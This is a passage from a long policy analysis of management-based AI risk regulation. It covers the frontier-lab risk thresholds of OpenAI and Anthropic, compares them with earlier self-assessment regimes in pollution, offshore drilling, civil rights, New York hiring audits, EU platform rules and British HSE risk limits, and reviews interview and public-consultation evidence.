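OpenAI's framework committed it to "halt further development" at its highest level, Critical, until it had adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. According to *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release.

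So the threshold did affect the company's actions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were adequate, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. A rewrite prompted by a security failure may well produce stricter rules, but outsiders have to trust that it will, because the company sets both the old standard and the new one.

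Anthropic's difficult threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats it as met if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have done before. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the rate means

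9 × 9 = 81 times better

and not 18 times, because each year's improvement multiplies the last.

On 8 July Anthropic revised the definition so that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down, leaving overall progress steady. The company explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress might continue. The reason is fair, but another company might have preferred an earlier warning.

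In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

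Setting the threshold at a factor of two reflects a judgment about how much warning is enough. When an estimate is as close to the threshold as 1.97, someone must also decide whether doubt counts for or against the developer. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models. It had redacted some of its forecasts from the public record, so readers could not check the basis for this decision.

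Crossing the threshold calls for more ambitious security research, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and an outside review of its risk reports, but does not trigger an automatic halt. However, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. This is good evidence for defenders of flexible rules, because a company used its discretion to be more cautious than the law required. But the policy does not specify when such a voluntary pause must end.

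### Revisions and what they conceal

Anthropic updated its policy five times between February and July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Its public change log helps outsiders tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weaken commitments without a clear justification.

Some revisions are hard to classify even with a log. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying the old schedule led to rushed testing. The company may well have been right that fewer, better tests would be safer. But it also loosened a promise after narrowly missing it, and the miss was visible because the promise was precise.

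Anthropic's 2026 revisions expanded oversight in some ways and narrowed it in others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it limited access to the completely unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. It also began to require itself to disclose redactions publicly, as it was already doing.

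### The values in ordinary answers

Most conversations with a chatbot don't involve weapons or runaway research. Developers cover these conversations in separate documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how a model should behave and guide the people who train and test it.

Abortion is a useful comparison because people who agree on the medical facts still disagree about what is right. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on such questions and not volunteer an opinion. If asked, Claude may acknowledge having a view and politely decline to share it, much as a judge or civil servant might. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should by default take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions fairly, with attention to the evidence behind them.

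A user would probably notice little difference. Both companies favour reticence on contested moral questions, and neither wants its model to present a false balance where the evidence is clear. Deciding which questions count as contested is harder. A model that presents two sides on abortion but condemns slavery outright is following someone's judgment about where reasonable disagreement ends. Few people would object to that example, but people would disagree about many others, such as animal rights or the treatment of transgender athletes.

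Ziosi and colleagues describe two worries about leaving such choices to developers: the developers' staff are much less diverse than the people who use the models, and profit may influence the result. Some researchers have designed ways for a model to balance competing views. Others call this "pluralism washing", because a technical method for combining opinions does not change who has power over the system.

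None of the three legal instruments settles how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

- **Article 9** applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot isn't one. The AI Act does list systems intended to influence how people vote, so a chatbot built to sway an abortion referendum would need a risk-management process. The same model answering a student's question would not.
- **The Code** requires a developer to give the AI Office its model's principles, but it doesn't prescribe them. Its rules on harmful manipulation might apply if a model strategically distorted the beliefs of a large population. A balanced answer, or an openly stated opinion, would hardly qualify.
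- **SB 53** concerns catastrophic risk. A developer could reverse its model's position on abortion without mentioning it in its safety framework.

Risk-management law affects a model's everyday behaviour when an ordinary question could also help an attacker. A biology student who asks how to grow a dangerous microbe may trigger a filter that Anthropic installed to guard against weapons development, while a trusted laboratory can obtain an exemption. All three instruments largely let the developer decide how strict such a filter is.

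Companies have already chosen the values behind most of a model's other answers, and these laws barely address those choices, so the charge that the laws delegate them to companies is misdirected. A legislature could set strict numerical limits on catastrophic risk without changing a sentence of the constitution or the Model Spec. To influence a model's moral or political answers, it would have to regulate them directly, as China does, with all the dangers of state-imposed values.

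## How similar rules worked in other fields

No company has yet had to comply with Article 9, and no court has ruled on an alleged breach of SB 53. Most of the evidence on the effects of requiring firms to manage their own risks comes from older rules on pollution, workplaces, hiring and online platforms. Some of those rules reduced harm, but others left outsiders unable to tell whether anyone was better off.

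### When management-based rules should work

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account in their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*. Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, sums up the theory in the Nicholas School of the Environment's *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*: a management rule suits an industry best when its firms differ widely, the regulator cannot measure their performance directly, and better management lowers the risk.

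Risk-management rules suit food production because a juice press and a fish cannery have different hazards, inspectors can't test every carton, and careful routines prevent much contamination. Foodborne illness fell after regulators required producers to plan for such hazards, as Coglianese and Crum note in arguing for similar AI rules.

Firms don't always look on their own for changes that would help both the environment and their profits, because searching takes staff time and a manager may doubt that the savings will justify it. Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that firms tend to make these changes once a law forces them to look.

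Coglianese and Lazer also warned that a regulator that knows too little about an industry to write fixed standards may not know enough to recognise good management either.

Coglianese and Nash report on a workshop whose participants added that the government should state a clear goal for the rule, tie that goal to measures that allow comparison between firms and over time, and give firms enough reason to take the work seriously. This advice is in tension with the theory, which recommends management rules where performance is hard to measure. In those fields, it is also hard to find out whether the rules work.

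### Pollution plans in fourteen states

The best evidence in favour of management rules comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals, where the data are unusually good. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for instance, made manufacturers write plans but did not use the plans to impose emission limits or require particular equipment.

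Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to such laws with those that weren't. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, describing her research before she published this article, put the difference in toxic-release reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds.

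That figure is the difference between two reductions. If a plant under a planning law cut its releases by 100,000 pounds while a comparable plant elsewhere cut them by 40,000, only the extra 60,000 would count as the law's effect. Without this comparison, the law could get credit for improvements that factories everywhere were making.

The first study leaves some doubt because its data came from the factories' own reports to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory might also reduce its use of a listed chemical just enough to escape the planning duty, with little change in the overall danger. Pounds are a crude measure of harm, since a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen. Even so, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a second study, used the different dates on which states adopted such programmes and found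 strong evidence that the programmes can affect pollution.

It is less clear how long such gains last. A factory's first plan will probably find the cheapest savings, and many people at the workshop thought the largest improvements needed heavy investment, which planning alone was unlikely to produce. Others expected the main benefits to come later, when companies designed new products and production lines.

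Other programmes did less well. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 factories and compared those whose customers had required them to adopt environmental management systems with those that had no system. The factories with systems reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no significant difference in air and water emissions, which the law already regulated. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and reported cleaner operations, but they had made many of the improvements before the programme began.

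In Boston, the federal government set a goal of making the Charles River fit for fishing and swimming by 2005. The water became much cleaner, and researchers gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that followed the announcement.

Coglianese and Nash concluded that management rules can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese described the gains from flexible rules as marginal and sometimes only potential.

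The pollution laws also had an easier task than AI rules do. States could let each factory set its own target because fewer pounds of a chemical were almost always better, and a factory that used less also spent less on it. When the imaginary hiring company must choose between fewer errors overall and more equal errors, neither option is as clearly better. Rejecting fewer qualified people also doesn't necessarily save the company money.

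### Offshore drilling and rare disasters

Catastrophic AI risks resemble oil-well blowouts more than routine pollution. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a spill of four to five million barrels of oil. American regulators then required offshore operators to analyse their risks and write safety plans, as several other countries already did.

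Officials from Britain, Norway and Australia told an American hearing that such rules had made drilling safer. According to Bennear's essay, they relied mostly on anecdotes and some limited data on near misses. Better evidence is hard to get because a rig can operate for years without an accident and still be dangerous. Suppose one rig has a 1% chance of a blowout each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The chance that each goes ten years without one is

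0.99^10 ≈ 0.90 for the first rig

0.999^10 ≈ 0.99 for the second

so a clean ten-year record hardly distinguishes them, although one is ten times as dangerous.

Bennear also doubted that a written plan would change decisions on the rig. Early estimates put the cost of Deepwater Horizon at about $37 billion in damages and fines. Suppose that skipping a test saves $100,000 and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster on that scale. The expected cost is

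$37 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $37,000

so the shortcut looks profitable, even to a firm that would pay for all the damage. If crews make 10,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. A safety plan might even encourage shortcuts if each crew assumed that somebody else was being careful.

The countries with the most experience of offshore drilling use management rules alongside other kinds of rules. *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear 2015) found that the United States, Britain and Norway were converging on a mix of management rules, prescriptive rules, and strict liability, which makes a company pay for damage even if it was not careless.

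### Civil rights policies as signs of compliance

Firms can also influence what a law means. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to prove they had obeyed it. Many responded with anti-harassment policies, formal evaluations and grievance procedures.

In *When organizations rule*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman, with Krieger and other colleagues, found that these policies and procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then in court. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations subject to a law helped determine what judges thought it required. An employer could present its grievance office to a judge as evidence of compliance even if the office rejected every complaint.

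*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) developed this into a general account of why civil rights law may do little to reduce inequality at work. In discussing the book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three factors that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. AI law has all three. "Acceptable" is ambiguous, neither the AI Act nor the Code measures whether residual risk is in fact acceptable, and an industry of lawyers, consultants and auditors is emerging to advise companies on what will satisfy the authorities.

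Edelman's evidence poses problems for both sides of the AI debate, however. In the Civil Rights Act, Congress banned a result rather than requiring a management process, and employers turned the ban into procedures that courts came to accept. The same could happen if a legislature simply told AI developers not to discriminate and nobody defined how to measure discrimination. Internal procedures may also do some good, since a grievance office that upholds justified complaints is better than none.

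### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has a law close to what critics want for the imaginary hiring company. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and notify applicants.

The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If hiring software selects 40% of one group and 16% of another, the lower group's ratio is

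16 ÷ 40 = 0.4

The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish this figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well face a claim under other discrimination laws.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

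These percentages are not compliance rates, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might have concluded that the law did not cover its software, or might use no such software. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with audits did. Neither the students nor a real applicant could tell where in that range the true rate fell. The AI Act gives similar discretion to the provider of a listed system, which can avoid obligations by concluding that the system poses no significant risk.

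The city's enforcement agency did not find much more. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work over the two years to June 2025. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), warned employers not to assume their existing audits were compliant.

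The agency relied on complaints and received only two in two years, which is hardly evidence that applicants were content. Consumer Reports was one of the organisations behind the student investigation, and its account, *New Research*, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the audits and notices. Even an applicant who found an audit would learn only how the tool treated groups, not whether it had wrongly rejected that applicant.

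### Platforms' assessments of their own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more documents. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic" risks of their services every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. In November 2024, 19 of them began publishing the results, which ran to thousands of pages, according to Lawfare.

The law lists broad types of risk but leaves companies to define them more precisely. In *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, Bernard (2024) found that Meta had divided the list into seven risks and added an eighth category for deceptive and misleading content. So companies may use this freedom to add to their duties as well as reduce them.

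TikTok's treatment of elections is a more worrying example. TikTok spent eight pages of its report on elections and public debate, but the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that it had defined the risk mainly as the spread of election misinformation. The report did not mention networks of fake accounts or manipulation of TikTok's recommendation system. The European Commission later investigated TikTok over those dangers. TikTok's assessment could therefore be thorough by its own definition and still miss what most concerned the regulator.

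Critics also had trouble checking whether the companies' safeguards worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, found that the first reports largely neglected how platform design contributes to risk and were vague about data, metrics and methods. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, raised questions about redactions and inconsistent formats.

Without common metrics, even honest reports are hard to compare. Suppose one platform removes 90% of harmful posts, but people view the rest five million times. Another platform of the same size removes only 60%, but so quickly that people view harmful posts one million times in total. The first company can choose to report removals and the second can choose to report views, so that each looks better than the other.

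The risk assessments did not improve enough to satisfy critics. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analysed three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, and found five major gaps. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports its view that the assessments, in their present form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. These critics mostly campaign for stricter platform regulation, but anyone can check their criticism against the companies' own reports.

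The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, has started to compare the results. It published an overview of the most prominent risks, based on the platforms' reports, independent research and civil society contributions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, later editions will cover good practice in more depth as data on the effectiveness of safeguards become available. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments more critically. Otherwise, a company's definition of a risk could gradually become the regulator's, much as employers' policies influenced the courts in Edelman's account.

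### Britain's limits on the risk of death

British safety regulators leave the process to firms but state publicly how much risk is too much. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divided risks into three regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the HSE later applied the approach to workplace risks in general.

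| Region | A person's yearly risk of death | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep up ordinary precautions |

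The stricter limit for the public is a value choice. Workers are paid for their work and have some say in how they do it, while a factory's neighbours may get nothing in return for the risk. HSE made that choice openly and consulted on its general framework.

In the middle region, the firm analyses its own risks and proposes safeguards, and HSE can challenge the firm's judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the phrase "reasonably practicable" lets HSE set goals for firms instead of prescribing what they do. This is management-based regulation of the kind Coglianese and Crum want for AI, with an upper limit on risk that the firm did not choose. HSE puts a worker's average yearly risk of a fatal accident at below 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit, so most of the safety must come from something other than the limit.

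Radiation shows how a regulator can turn a limit on risk into something an inspector can measure. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* explains that scientists in the 1970s expected a yearly dose of 50 millisieverts to give a worker a 0.062% chance of fatal cancer. That is

1 ÷ 0.00062 ≈ 1,600

or about one in 1,600, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. In 1985 British regulations therefore made 50 millisieverts the maximum. Scientists later reappraised the data on which the estimate relied. If they had found the danger to be twice as great, the same dose would have carried a risk of one in 800, and regulators would have had to lower the maximum dose. They could have done so without reopening the question of how much risk a worker should bear.

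The system has weaknesses. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* guides HSE's own decisions, as Brightmine's *R2P2* points out, so its figures don't bind companies. Industry often uses them as targets anyway, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to how it does so in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One easy mistake is to apply the limit to each hazard separately. A worker who faces ten hazards, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, has a total yearly risk of about 1 in 200, five times the limit.

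A limit on each person's risk would also miss most of the danger from an AI catastrophe. The two imaginary developers each estimated a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected toll of ten deaths a year. For each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, that is a yearly risk of about one in 45 million, far inside the broadly acceptable region.

HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It proposed treating an accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If a regulator tightened that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a disaster that kills 100,000 would be

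1/5,000 × 50/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

Neither developer would come close to meeting HSE's criterion. Even the strict developer's limit of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times higher than the criterion allows. A regulator might reasonably scale the limit differently. HSE also wrote its criterion for industrial sites, where engineers know much more about how accidents happen than anyone knows about AI catastrophes. A precise limit is of little use if estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand.

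### Could similar limits protect fundamental rights?

People agree on what a death is, so regulators can count deaths across very different industries. Discrimination, lost privacy and affronts to dignity have no common unit, so nobody can add them up and compare the total with a limit.

Part of the British approach still applies to AI. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three regions as applying to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". The AI Act's list of banned practices is already an unacceptable region. A regulator could add worked examples for each region: interferences with rights that no benefit would justify, those that a provider must reduce as far as it reasonably can, and those that need only ordinary care. Providers would still have to decide where a new case belonged, but they could compare it with the examples.

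Regulators can also set numbers for a single right in a single setting. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule" for hiring and other selection decisions. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. The hiring software with an impact ratio of 0.4 would fail this test. The rule only triggered closer scrutiny, so an employer could still defend a lower ratio, and a higher one did not prove that the employer was treating people fairly. This partly answers Gornet and Maxwell's worry that a threshold for unfairness becomes a permitted level of discrimination.

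Even so, the agencies first had to choose what to compare, and they chose selection rates among all applicants rather than among qualified applicants. Setting a numerical limit on deaths requires deciding only how much to accept of something already agreed to be a harm, while setting a limit on discrimination also requires deciding which differences count as harm. That is a good reason for a public body to set the discrimination limit after hearing from the people affected.

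The nuclear regulator ONR publishes a version of the 1992 document that allows different limits for different industries but requires regulators always to be clear about the limits they apply. AI regulators could likewise set one limit for hiring software and another for medical tools.

### What separated the better cases, and where AI rules stand

| Field | Measure of success | Main outside check | Record |
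|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Pounds released | State regulators and a public register | Larger reductions than at comparable plants |
| Offshore drilling | Few accidents to count | Regulators who review safety plans | Favourable opinions, little data |
| Discrimination at work | Disputed | Courts | Policies became symbols of compliance |
| Hiring software in New York | Impact ratio, with no minimum | A city agency that relied on complaints | 18 audits found at 391 employers |
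| Large online platforms | Chosen largely by each company | Paid auditors and the Commission | Long reports that are hard to compare |
| Workplace deaths in Britain | Risk of death | HSE inspectors | Average risk far below the public limit |

Six cases from such different fields can't prove why some rules worked better than others. But in the two cases where they worked better, the public could count the harm and agreed that there should be less of it, and an outside body could check the firms' figures, at least to some extent. Publication alone achieved less. Platforms published thousands of pages without common measures, and New York's employers could avoid disclosure by deciding that the law did not cover their software.

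For hiring software, AI law could meet the first condition fairly easily. A provider can calculate each group's error and selection rates, but Article 9 sets no goal for them, and the draft standard lets the provider choose the criteria. Catastrophic risk from AI is more like the risk in offshore drilling. Developers can measure what a model can do, but they can learn little about safety from a year without a disaster.

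Inspection is even weaker. The AI Office's chairs thought the office needed far more staff, most member states have yet to set up the bodies that would enforce Article 9, and California has no routine audits of frontier developers. The problems that New York City's reviewers missed suggest how much inspection matters.

California has the strongest rule on public reporting, because SB 53 makes large developers publish their whole frameworks, apart from permitted redactions. Signatories of the Code need only publish summaries, and only where necessary. Article 9 doesn't require providers to publish their risk assessments. A job applicant rejected by hiring software in Europe may therefore learn even less about the software than a New Yorker could from a published bias audit.

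## What interviews and surveys show about who should choose

Laws and published frameworks show what companies may decide, but not how the people inside them decide it. The best evidence on that comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It draws on 38 interviews, held between summer 2024 and early 2025, about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers (organisations that use AI systems), five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The systems dealt with asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, all areas the AI Act treats as sensitive.

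### How organisations judge risks to rights

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Many also considered discrimination, and they were more aware of it than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020. But nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. An organisation that overlooks a right will not decide how much risk to it is acceptable.

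Some of the systems assessed how well young children read. One deployer realised that the software might underrate children who spoke another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts. Another deployer mentioned a letter telling parents that the AI's analysis was "completely objective". Parents who believed this would have had no reason to ask how many misjudgements were acceptable.

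Organisations that did consider a risk acceptable often reached that view informally. One deployer of an asylum tool worked from the "unspoken" premise that the tool did not compromise the right to asylum. One provider of hiring software asked, "What is acceptable and how to measure it?" A deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age but made no new policies in response. Many interviewees relied on a person to check the software's output, although people tend to trust such output too readily. In most cases FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen a safeguard or whether it worked.

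These answers support the critics' premise that managing risk involves value choices, but they complicate the claim that developers make those choices, because often nobody seems to have chosen deliberately. The software misjudges people either way, but the remedy may differ. A company that knowingly chose a lax limit probably needs a stricter one imposed from outside. If a company never considered the question, a law requiring it to do so might help, much as planning laws helped factories find ways to pollute less.

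The interviews weaken the defenders' premise that developers know best. Developers may well know most about how their software works, but those interviewed knew little about the rights it could affect. FRA thinks oversight bodies also lack evidence on how AI affects rights in practice, so regulators don't necessarily know more.

FRA relied on what people told it, and some accounts conflicted. A deployer of software that assesses prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias, while an expert said the software appeared to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. The sample was small, and FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, even anonymously. If those who agreed took rights more seriously than those who refused, ordinary practice may be worse than the study suggests. But practice may have improved since the interviews, which ended more than a year before the draft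 standard on risk management appeared.

### The help they asked for

Most interviewees outside law enforcement wanted practical guidance, such as templates, checklists and training. A deployer in the asylum sector wanted guidance that was easy to use and not "halfway vague". But an organisation in public benefits complained that it was already overwhelmed by well-meaning guidelines.

People working on hiring software wanted to know how to measure bias. One deployer had learned to pick a metric that non-technical colleagues could understand, but said "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Data protection makes measurement harder, because a company needs applicants' ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, and CVs often don't give it. One provider used nationality instead and admitted it was a poor substitute.

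The imaginary hiring company could mislead itself badly this way. Suppose its software passes 40% of 800 applicants from the ethnic majority and 20% of 200 from a minority, an impact ratio of 0.5. One hundred people in each group are foreign nationals, and nationality makes no difference to their chances. If the company compares nationalities, it finds that

(700 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 800 = 37.5% of citizens pass

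(100 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.2) ÷ 200 = 30% of foreign nationals pass

The ratio is now 0.8, just high enough to satisfy the American four-fifths rule, although minority applicants still have only half the majority's chance.

Better guidance could prevent this mistake, but it would not tell the company what ratio to accept. The procedure FRA suggests ends with the questions of whether the remaining risks are proportionate to the system's benefits and whether an alternative without AI would do. Few of the interviewees seem to have asked themselves such searching questions, and the provider would still be the first to answer them.

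Companies that build AI are often unsure what the law expects of them. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Many didn't know what evidence would show that they had complied, particularly on bias. Only a small fraction actively helped write the standards that might clarify this, and several said the process favoured larger corporations. An earlier Ada Lovelace Institute study, based partly on interviews with standards experts, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to resolve the hard political questions.

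This supports the critics' premise that the law leaves the choices open. It also suggests that some companies, especially small ones, would gladly give up some discretion in exchange for a clear rule. A startup that expects to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff may see an undefined duty mainly as an expense. Kilian and colleagues point out that standards with thresholds would still let companies choose how to meet them. They have interests of their own, since Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Companies that ask for clear limits may also hope that those limits will be lenient.

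### What the public says

Most Europeans want public authorities to be involved. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025 and cited by FRA, 83% considered it important for public authorities to shape the development of AI and other digital technologies so that they respect people's rights and values. This is hard to read as support for leaving everything to companies. But the question didn't ask people to choose who should have a say, so those who agreed could also want companies, independent experts and users to have one.

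The result also doesn't show that people want the government to choose a model's values. One respondent might have been thinking of a regulator that stops hiring software from discriminating, and another of an official who decides what a chatbot tells children about their country's history. Both would count towards the 83%, although only the second wants the kind of state control that defenders of process rules fear most. A more useful poll would ask about a particular decision. For instance, it could ask whether the company that sells hiring software, the employer, a regulator or parliament should decide how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject.

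Answers also depend on which use of a technology the question describes. In April and May 2024, another Eurobarometer survey asked about 26,400 people what they thought of digital technologies, including AI, at work. 57% were negative about using them to select job applicants, and 36% were positive. For gathering additional information about applicants, 50% were negative and 43% positive. With so many respondents, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

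The same survey found that 62% thought the latest digital technologies had a positive impact on social security benefits, and 22% a negative one. But the question covered everything from looking up one's rights online to having benefits automatically removed. Some respondents may have answered positively because they like claiming a pension through an app, without approving of software that stops payments.

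The split over hiring fits the defenders' premise that citizens disagree, but it doesn't show that they disagree about values. Some may believe that software is less biased than a human recruiter, and others that it is more biased. Better evidence could in principle settle that dispute, whereas Rawls had in mind disagreements that would remain even with better evidence.

FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, six each about education, employment and law enforcement. The jobseekers saw advantages in AI recruitment, but most worried that it could reinforce bias, and they wanted to know when employers used it. Parents wanted teachers' judgment to remain central, and several wanted various stakeholders involved in decisions about AI in schools. A person in Spain asked how anyone could complain about a police system without knowing it existed. Eighteen people are too few to represent Europeans,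 but much of what they wanted was procedural: information, human judgment and a way to object. A provider could satisfy Article 9 without giving them most of this.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers have also asked the public for its views. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but they admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused. This made the exercise easier to run, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI without taking an interest in it.

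The organisers then made many decisions themselves. They removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, and merged similar ones. They kept only statements with enough support in both opinion groups that emerged from the voting. About half the concepts and values in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

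Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias, and people found the two equally helpful and harmless.

But requiring consensus left the hardest questions unanswered. The organisers left out a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither won enough support across both groups. A model still has to respond when these values conflict, and without guidance from the public, its response depends on other choices the developer makes in training.

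Participants agreed on most statements, which weakens the argument that disagreement is a reason to leave everything open. A legislature could at least enact what nearly everyone accepts. But some of the agreement may be shallow, because the public constitution favours "fair treatment", which is as open to interpretation as "fairness" in the codes of ethics that Gabriel discusses.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

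Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. Around a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), they did not read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of an AI model it had told to apply the Spec.

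Participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

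An average of 80% can also describe very different situations. Each of 1,000 people might have agreed with the Spec four times out of five, or 800 might always have agreed and 200 never, in which case the Spec would fail the same minority every time. OpenAI recognises that disagreements among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, but its proposals focused on preferences that participants shared.

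Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

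OpenAI was sensible to be careful about political content, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive message that looks harmless to one reader could do damage if a campaign sent millions of tailored versions. But OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give this danger, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also considered changes to a rule less likely the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

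Both consultations concerned how models should behave in conversation, which risk-management laws mostly don't cover. A 2023 pilot dealt more directly with the risks those laws address. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how the Collective Intelligence Project gathered a prioritised list of AI risks from the US public, which was meant to inform testing and release criteria. A developer could use such a list to decide what to test first, but not to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of disaster was low enough to release a model.

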